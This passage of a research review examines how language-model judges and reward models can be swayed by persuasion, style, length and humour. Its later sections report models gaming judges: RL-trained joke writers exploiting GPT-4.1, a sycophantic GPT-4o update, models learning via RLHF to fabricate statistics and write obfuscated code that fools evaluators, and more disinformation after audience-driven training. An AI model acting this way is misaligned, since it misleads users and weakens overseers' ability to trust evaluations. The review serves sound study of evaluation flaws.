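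So content plays some part, but Suttle and Lillis say they cannot measure its share. Their comparison with human readers suggests that something besides legal quality may have affected the model judges' ratings. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

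### Whether newer judges resist

Hwang and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. More recent results suggest that some of the strongest models are harder to persuade, at least under some conditions. The table shows how often judges in Cai and colleagues' study rejected wrong answers.

| Judge | No explanation | Ordinary justification | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
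| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Average of eight open models | 46.1% | 25.0% | 25.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The content of the explanation seemed to have little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, while Luna became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. There were only 96 wrong answers, so each one changes the rejection rate by about a percentage point, and these gains come from a handful of verdicts. Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

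As in the mathematics experiment, the judges' error rate without explanations was larger than the increase that explanations caused. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers when they came with no explanation. Knowing the answer protected judges considerably, but not fully. On a set of easy questions that they could answer correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 77% after a persuasive argument.

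The legal study found larger differences between models. Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide a case on the facts alone. They then presented the facts again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the other side, and counted how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% to 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% to 18% |
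| GPT-5.1 | 17% to 19% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% to 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% to 93% |

Each range covers two settings, one with more reasoning and one with less. Either verdict was defensible in these hard cases, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake, but a judge that does so nine times out of ten is showing little independent judgment.

The resistance also depended on how the argument was presented. When the conversation included Claude Sonnet 4.5's earlier verdict and a user then argued for the other side, Claude changed its verdict in 55% to 66% of trials, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate stayed at about 10%. This weakness should matter less on a leaderboard than in a chat, because a judge comparing two strangers' answers has no user arguing with it.

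A low persuadability score can be misleading, too. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was one of the least persuadable judges in the contest between two advocates. But it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers just swapped the order of the two sides, and a one-sided argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. Its low score apparently came more from failing to tell good arguments from bad ones than from resisting clever advocates. Order had some effect on every judge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed 11% of its verdicts when the sides were swapped.

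### Ornate nonsense

Unlike these experiments, Christoph Heilig's tests heavily decorated prose with nearly all the meaning removed. According to The Star, he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon to make increasingly far-fetched versions, and repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

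Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's newest. They consistently preferred nonsense from the far end of the scale, such as "cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void", even with their reasoning features switched on. When he added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, it could raise or lower their assessments.

The result about arguments matters more for judging ordinary answers, because literary quality is partly a matter of taste. A reader who admires difficult modern poetry might credit a strange phrase for its imagery, but adding a meaningless sentence about photons to an argument only makes it harder to read. The effect went in both directions, though, so the judges weren't simply rewarding ornament.

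The Star's account, from the news agency AFP, gives no scores for this still unreviewed research, so the size of the preference is unclear. It also mentions no human comparison group, so Henry Shevlin could be right to doubt that people are very different from the models. The favourable ratings for Dr Fox's meaningless lecture support his view. The Villanova readers who preferred clear, direct stories are evidence against it, though none of them had to rate nonsense. Asking people to score Heilig's phrases would be an easy way to test it.

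After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun labeling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had changed the model to recognize them. If so, a model could pass the original test and still rate new nonsense of the same kind highly. Shevlin thinks the weakness leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

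### Formality and length

Nonsense is rare in real answers, so differences in everyday taste probably affect more verdicts. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for such differences without deciding in advance what they would be. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared in Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge them too. They left out requests with an objectively correct answer, so the results concern only taste.

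A program converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network searched for recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. GPT-5.1 then described each difference in words. Another model checked the 32 descriptions against new examples, and 18 held up. The researchers then estimated how much each difference affected the choices of people and models, holding answer length fixed.

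All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people slightly preferred the latter. People were more receptive than the models to answers that presented a situation as a chance for personal growth, and the models leaned more towards emotions and empathy than people did. These answers differ in content as well as wording.

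The models agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. Models from three companies therefore share some preferences that people don't, and a developer can't remove those preferences just by replacing one judge with another. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, probably in part because it more strongly preferred answers that refuse harmful requests.

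Style preferences differed most clearly for replies to academics' questions on Reddit, where users tended to prefer concise, informal replies and GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. This fits Feuer and colleagues' finding that a GPT judge heavily penalized concise answers, and suggests that a model judge would be a poor guide to what these users want.

Some of the difference may be due to Reddit itself, where a chatty tone is normal and votes also reflect each forum's customs. In the legal advice forum, for instance, users rated automated replies that pointed to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them. Across the two forums, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so it usually chose the reply that users liked less.

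## Whether judges can tell what is funny

Model judges and people already disagree about formality and length, and jokes leave even more room for differences in taste. Recognising a good joke is also different from rewarding one in an answer meant to inform, such as the funny explanation of why ice floats. A judge could see that the explanation is funny and still mark it down because the user didn't ask for comedy. Another might reward anything that looks like an attempt at a joke, without being able to tell whether it is funny.

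### The New Yorker's caption contest

Each week The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. The public rates them online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and the ratings are used to rank them. In 2024 Jifan Zhang and colleagues published eight years of this data, with over 250 million ratings of about 2.2 million captions. They found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote weaker captions than the top human entrants.

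Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the rankings to test judges instead of writers in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*. The judge sees two captions for the same cartoon, one from the top ten and one from places 1,000 to 1,009, and picks the funnier. Random guessing would be right half the time. A harder version uses captions from places 30 to 39 and 300 to 309. Even the caption in 1,000th place ranks above about 5,000 others, so the judge is usually choosing between two reasonable jokes.

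Models worked from a written description of the cartoon. Five well-known people associated with the contest, including cartoonists and editors, did the same task but saw the cartoon itself.

| Judge | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30s against 300s |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| o3 | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o trained on the public's choices | 84.7% | 63.0% |
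| Experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. Because the experts judged only 50 cartoons, the gap between their majority vote and the trained model is too small to show which is better.

Failing to get the joke wasn't the untrained models' main problem. A humour expert found that more than 85% of the explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, captured what was funny about a caption. Giving GPT-4o these explanations raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%. Telling it to judge as a particular kind of person did no better. It scored 73.5% both as Mankoff and with no role. The most successful role, a female lawyer, got six more pairs right out of 200, which could easily be luck.

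Zhou and colleagues improved GPT-4o's accuracy by training it on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, along with explanations and the public's preferences. On 100 other cartoons, its accuracy was 84.7% according to the published paper and 82.4% according to the first version. The researchers conclude that the model had lacked knowledge of this audience's taste.

That seems right, but it is narrower than having a sense of humour. The training and test captions came from the same contest and the same places in the ranking, so the model could have learned patterns that wouldn't hold for another audience. The result is mildly encouraging for preference models, which learn from people's choices in much the same way. With enough votes on jokes, a developer could probably build one that matches a particular audience's taste, but general preference data contains few jokes.

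### Choosing a card

The models in the caption study are now old. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a deliberately tasteless card. In the online version, a player picks the funniest of ten cards. The researchers took 4,947 rounds and showed the models each round's ten cards twice, in different orders.

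The models matched the player's choice between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. One person's favourite is hard to predict, even from other people's choices. Choosing cards by their general popularity would have matched it 19.1% of the time, and a program trained on players' choices matched it 19.8% of the time. The data doesn't show how often two people would pick the same card, so the best possible score is unknown, and the models may not be far below it.

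The models agreed with each other much more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds. They seem to share a taste that differs from the players'. They could also agree this often if each had a good idea of average human taste, because an average is steadier than any one player's choice. But then they should have done at least as well as the popularity rule, and none did.

Every model except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodies and bodily fluids 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people. All five models chose cards about politics and society about half as often as people did. Position also affected their choices, with DeepSeek's model favouring the third card in the list and Grok the last. Fettach and colleagues then built a formula that used only each card's topics and position, not the sentence. It predicted more than a third of the choices made by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. The joke is supposed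 to depend on how the card fits the sentence, so these models were partly choosing cards regardless of the sentence. The success of the popularity rule suggests that people do this too, though less predictably.

### Whose sense of humour

Matching the judgments of people in general may be the wrong target if people laugh at different things. In *Who Laughs with Whom?*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of voters with different tastes in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players write witty responses to a prompt. They collected 57,751 votes cast by 276 regular voters on an Oogiri website.

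To find the audiences, they listed the responses each voter had chosen, giving less weight to responses that many others had also chosen. A clustering program then grouped voters with similar lists. It produced seven groups that overlapped heavily, scoring 0.025 on a standard measure of separation where 1 means distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

For each group, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model that compares features of the responses. When one response gets more votes than another, every feature found only in the winner counts as beating every feature found only in the loser. The features were 45 aspects of wording, such as length and punctuation, and 11 types of joke, which GPT-5.1 labelled.

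| Group | Rewarded most | Penalised most |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Brackets, dialogue, several sentences | Self-deprecation, surreal nonsense, responses short for the prompt |
| C1 | Self-deprecation, ending on an adjective, personification | Names taken from the prompt, exaggeration, trailing off |
| C2 | Self-deprecation, miniature stories, ending on a question | Names taken from the prompt, trailing off, exaggeration |
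| C3 | Brackets, trailing off, many spaces | Miniature stories, exaggeration, verbs taken from the prompt |
| C4 | Trailing off, self-deprecation, brackets | Slang, exaggeration, meta-humour |
| C5 | Slang, exaggeration, names taken from the prompt | Surreal nonsense, ending on an adjective, very long responses |
| C6 | Surreal nonsense, names taken from the prompt, parody | Trailing off, slang, brackets |

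Some differences between groups are large, such as self-deprecation, which scores −0.61 in C0 and +0.61 in C1. But with so many features and such indistinct groups, some of these scores are probably due to chance, and a preference for brackets is hard to interpret. Most groups liked wordplay and medium-length responses, and many marked down very long ones.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked the funniest response to each of 897 prompts, from about 16 candidates on average. Their preferences most resembled those of C0, the group that likes dialogue and several sentences. The correlations between their feature scores and C0's were 0.57 for GPT-5.1, 0.52 for Claude and 0.39 for Gemini. When all voters were pooled, the correlations were negative, from −0.22 to −0.36. One reason is that the models favoured very long responses, a preference also seen with other kinds of answer,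 although brevity is usually part of the skill in this game.

Assigning a role worked better here than in the caption study. When Murakami and colleagues told Gemini to judge as a 45-year-old woman, its correlation with C0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The effects were weaker for the other two models. The two studies also measured different things, and a model's general preferences can move closer to a group's without the model picking more of the group's favourites.

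### Scoring jokes from 0 to 3

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to rate how funny a text is without comparing it to another. Toplyn and Amir tested this in *JEST* with 80 two-sentence texts. ChatGPT wrote the opening sentences. A joke-writing program called Witscript wrote the punchlines, and GPT-5.1 wrote ordinary second sentences for the texts that were meant not to be funny.

Seven professional television joke writers rated how an audience of typical American adults would react, from 0 (no reaction) to 3 (a laugh). A joke about pyjamas that look like office clothes, so that you can get fired and go straight back to bed, received a 2. Toplyn and Amir based the final scores on only three of the seven writers, chosen afterwards because their ratings were the most evenly spread. These three also gave higher ratings than the other four. Using only their ratings made little difference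 to the order of the texts, but it nearly doubled the share rated very funny, from 18% to 35%.

The table shows each model's agreement with the three writers, measured by weighted kappa. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Model judge | Agreement with the writers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 |
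| GPT-5.3 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-codex | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-pro | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.29 |

Toplyn and Amir call the best results substantial agreement, which is correct by the usual conventions, but the test may be easier than it looks because about a quarter of the texts are not funny at all. A judge that gave 0 to those texts and 2 to everything else, with no idea which jokes were better than others, would get a kappa of about 0.75, according to a rough calculation from the published distribution of ratings. Its rank correlation with the writers would be about 0.78, the same as GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 may well be able to distinguish better jokes from worse ones, but the headline figures are not enough to establish this.

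This would also explain why the models look so much better here than in the card game. Telling a joke from an ordinary remark is a different skill from predicting which of two jokes an audience will prefer. GPT-5-nano's low score is a practical concern because it was the cheapest model in the test, and developers use model judges largely to save money.

### Training a model to amuse GPT-4.1

An informal experiment in 2025 used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly.

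At first GPT-4.1 rated each joke only on how funny it was, from 1 to 5. This led Qwen to repeat well-known jokes. The experimenters then switched to more detailed criteria that included originality. The scores rose, and the jokes became strings of absurdities, often with a second joke tacked on at the end. One joke, helped by an extra line about a tiny alien spaceship, scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

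The experimenters decided that originality now counted for too much, so they asked for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, to a maximum of 9 out of 10. Several of the favourites involved the devil cheating people, so the experimenters went back to an earlier stage of training and tried again. The final winner started with a cat and a laser pointer and later included wizardry, a portal to a realm of snacks, mice forming a union and a message sent on LinkedIn by mistake.

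The experimenters were much less amused than GPT-4.1, as were readers who discussed the result. One reader asked Claude 3.7 about the winning joke, and it gave the joke 6 out of 10 and a muddled explanation of why it was funny. After the reader asked for complete honesty and said that many other jokes, good and bad, would follow, Claude lowered the score to 3 and correctly complained that the joke was disjointed. When someone else tried this, Claude made the same complaint but still gave the joke 7. Another participant tried many instructions and found none that reliably got OpenAI's models to score the jokes below 7 or 8, even when the instructions said that non-sequiturs aren't funny.

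When Qwen was trained to write the least funny joke possible, the person running the test found the result funnier than the jokes that had been judged funniest. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning, scored 10 out of 10 for unfunniness with a question about a coffee bean at a prom, followed by a long run of gibberish.

This evidence is thin by ordinary standards. The runs took about half an hour each, the model writing the jokes was small, and the only human ratings were the opinions of a few people who knew how the jokes had been made. The scores went up without the jokes becoming funny to those readers, but it isn't clear that training made the jokes worse, because Qwen's first ones were already stale.

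The experiment also shows why a good result on a test like JEST offers limited reassurance. Nobody wrote the texts in that test to score well with the judge. During training, the writing model produces thousands of attempts and moves towards whatever the judge overrates, so a few consistent errors can matter more than good average agreement. A simpler case arose with *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a version of the Kimi K2 Thinking model trained to write jokes. Its grader, Qwen3-8B, needed a rule against signalling laughter, because otherwise the model would learn to end everything with something like "lmao" and an emoji.

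### Jokes in answers meant to inform

No published experiment seems to have added jokes to both correct and incorrect answers from a current model, then measured how people rate them and how many errors they catch. The votes in Anthropic's and Arena's data can't show how jokes affect either one, because too few of the answers were funny.

Such an experiment could use the plain and funny explanations of why ice floats, plus a second version of each that falsely says water shrinks when it freezes. Comparing the two true answers would show whether judges like the joke. Judges would also compare each false answer with the plain true one. If the funny false answer won more often than the plain false one, the joke would have helped the error win. A joke might distract readers from the mistake, or it might make them take the answer less seriously. People other than the judges would also need to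 rate the jokes, since an unfunny joke could easily have the opposite effect from a good one.

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) uses part of this design to study older adults' empathy with health stories written by a language model. The researchers prepared humorous and plain versions of each story and had 12 people check that the difference was noticeable. When the researchers excluded hurried responses, the humorous versions scored about 1.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 for being funny and lighthearted. So researchers can vary humour in health material, though a story about someone else's experience is very different from an answer to a medical question.

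Research on humorous chatbots has often focused on customer service. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, cites Shin, Bunosso and Levine (2023) on how a chatbot's humour affects consumers' evaluations of a service. A satisfied customer may have received the wrong information, so even if humour clearly improved these evaluations, that wouldn't answer the question about errors.

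Office workers say they don't want jokes from a chatbot. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), humour scored lowest of all the traits participants considered. They were more open to it in story writing and games, where some thought a chatbot without humour would seem cold. One participant said humour could make it seem that a request for help wasn't being taken seriously. Defenders of style would expect preferences to vary like this, since the same joke is welcome in one setting and a nuisance in another. But these are stated preferences, and PRISM's participants showed that what people say they want can be a poor guide to what they reward.

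The closest evidence from teaching suggests the opposite. Ware and Williams's students had come to learn something, and they still gave higher ratings to the lively, humorous lectures. But the actor was also energetic and expressive, so the experiment can't show how much his jokes contributed, and written answers lack that kind of delivery.

Model judges may mark down the wrong kind of humour more harshly, as GPT-4o mini did with Feuer and colleagues' deliberately obnoxious sarcasm. They could score a good answer with a gentle joke quite differently, and such an answer would be a better test than sarcasm or a lecture.

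## Whether leaderboards and training exploit the preference

In the informal joke-training experiment, GPT-4.1's scores rose while the jokes stayed unfunny, at least to the few people who read them. Whether something similar happens with ordinary answers depends partly on how heavily the reward weights style and partly on whether the model can improve anything else.

### How selection enlarges a small liking

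Suppose a developer uses best-of-N sampling with a preference model that gives style some weight:

reward = substance + b × style

In this example, substance and style each follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 across the answers to a question, and b is the weight of style relative to substance. Real answers may not be distributed this way, so the results below are an illustration, not an estimate for any actual model.

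The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average, on average. If ρ is the correlation between substance and style, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers changes them by

substance: 1.77 × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

style: 1.77 × (b + ρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

| Weight of style (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in substance | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|
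| 0 | 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.48 | +1.55 |

When b is 0.5, the selected answer is still far better in substance than an average one. Its substance falls only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.58. But it also has more style than about 79% of the model's ordinary answers, even though the preference model gives style only half the weight of substance.

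Raising N increases both gains in the same ratio, so on these assumptions harder selection doesn't turn a modest preference for style into a loss of substance. Substance falls only if b times ρ is below −1. Since a correlation can't be lower than −1, this requires the preference model to weigh style more heavily than substance and the most stylish answers to be among the weakest. That could happen if, for example, confident answers leave out warnings.

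Substance can stop improving much more easily than it can get worse. Suppose a question is so hard for the model that its answers vary only a fifth as much in substance as before. Selection then depends mostly on style, because the answers differ little in substance. With b at 0.5 and no correlation, the best of 16 gains 1.64 standard deviations in style and 0.13 in substance, measured on the original scale.

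Reinforcement learning can go further and make a style far more common than it was at the start, because each round trains a model that earlier rounds have already changed.

### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in detail. The company first noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include the words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming, because a single mention in a metaphor is harmless.

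The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its rate per response was about 78 times that of all other responses.

The instructions explain part of that gap, because a model told to be playful will choose more playful words. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, though even a small bonus can have an effect when training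 applies it many times.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy answers to the others. Together with the audit, the parallel rise makes transfer the most likely explanation, though some other cause could have affected both.

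OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Playful answers get higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for a later round of training by imitation, which makes it even more likely to mention them. A search of the imitation data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

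In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to telling the model not to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request.

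So training amplified a quirk of wording and spread it to answers where nobody had asked for it. Only the style is known to have changed. OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy, and an explanation can contain a goblin metaphor and still be correct. OpenAI had also deliberately encouraged the playful style that the quirk grew out of, so the case is not evidence that voters or annotators prefer goblin metaphors.

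OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model had become sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Endorsing a bad plan is a fault of substance, but OpenAI gave no figures for accuracy before and after the update,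 so the size of any loss is unknown.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known answers, which let them measure accuracy, and had people evaluate the results. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now old.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it, and an evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators could run the program and write their own tests. The 35 evaluators in the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students,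 and the ten in the programming task were students with Python experience. All earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. They rewarded one using a preference model built from Arena votes, and the other using a preference model built from people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research, where the evaluators had no time limit. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

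| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators who read arguments from the model trained on earlier verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

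If correctness did not change at all, the table's figures imply that wrong programs accounted for essentially all of the 14-point rise in approval for programming. For the reading model trained on Arena votes, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. The evaluators had therefore not simply become more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike.

The evaluators had not stopped trying, either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

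Only part of what the models learned counts as style, because making up convincing evidence is a fault of substance. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained subtler fallacies. The reading model also made up evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, whereas the trained model's looked convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

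The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model's faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's faulty answer to the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easier to catch because the code was clear. The tangled code won approval because it hid mistakes, so a warning about persuasive or flowery wording would not have helped.

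The experiment therefore shows training raising approval without making the models better at the tasks, or worse, apart from the occasional program like the one above. This fits the earlier illustration of a hard question, where a model can increase its reward more easily by improving how an answer looks than by getting it right. Stronger models could presumably solve these problems, but the same difficulty would arise with problems at the limit of their ability. The results also depend on the time limits. Evaluators with an hour for each program might have found many more of the mistakes, but Arena's voters probably spend less time than these evaluators did.

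Wen and colleagues also cite an older case in which quality did fall. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and it came to write long, lower-quality answers. The developers could see this by reading a few examples. Wen and colleagues argue that reading examples doesn't work as a safeguard when training has made the errors hard for people to notice.

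### Competing for an audience

Training that rewards popularity instead of apparent correctness may encourage a model more strongly to distort facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested such training on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were told to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

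For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 different people, who commented on the messages and voted for one. The model then learned to imitate the winner. In a second version of the training, which usually worked slightly better, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against a product description or article. In the earlier formula for how often a false answer wins, c was close to zero.

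After the second version of the training, the models won 50.5% to 57.5% of the votes against their untrained versions, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o then screened the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
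|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, the largest of which is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts. The rate nearly tripled, but more than 95% of the posts were still unflagged. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by over a quarter. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by only about four pitches in 1,024, and training hardly improved its sales, so the increase can't have been a trade-off for higher sales.

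Some of the false statements were also fairly minor. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another model's post said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. But readers are least likely to catch small inventions like these.

The researchers also showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The new pitches therefore appealed to people as well as to GPT-4o mini. False claims can explain little of this advantage, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the new pitches for misrepresentation, barely more than before training. Most of the advantage must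 have come from changes that GPT-4o did not flag, such as livelier wording or a better choice of details.

Substance did get worse here, because false statements became more common for most combinations of model and task. The increases were mostly small, however, and false statements became less common in Llama's posts. El and Zou compare the trained models mainly with untrained ones, so part of the change could be a side effect of further training on a model's own writing, regardless of which messages won. Training on randomly chosen messages would help to rule this out. Populist rhetoric is partly style, but it can also add new claims. For example, one candidate went from defending the Constitution to fighting the radical left's assault on it, which adds the claim that the radical left is attacking the Constitution.

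### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

A developer can also tune a model for real voters. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced its new models on April 5, advertised an Arena score of 1417. That score came from an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta released a different version to the public.

The experimental version ranked second on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the models' answers. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by April 12.

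In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena blamed Meta for interpreting its policy in a way that Arena did not expect from developers, and said it was changing its rules to prevent further confusion. Meta was less apologetic. In a statement that appears in the AI Incident Database, its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the experimental version "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena" and said that the company tries out all kinds of custom variants. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

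The drop from second to 32nd is strong evidence that tuning a model for chat can greatly improve its rank, but weaker evidence that voters rewarded style over substance. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to fifth place. The rest of its advantage came either from features the adjustment missed, such as tone, or from answers that were in some respects better than the released version's.

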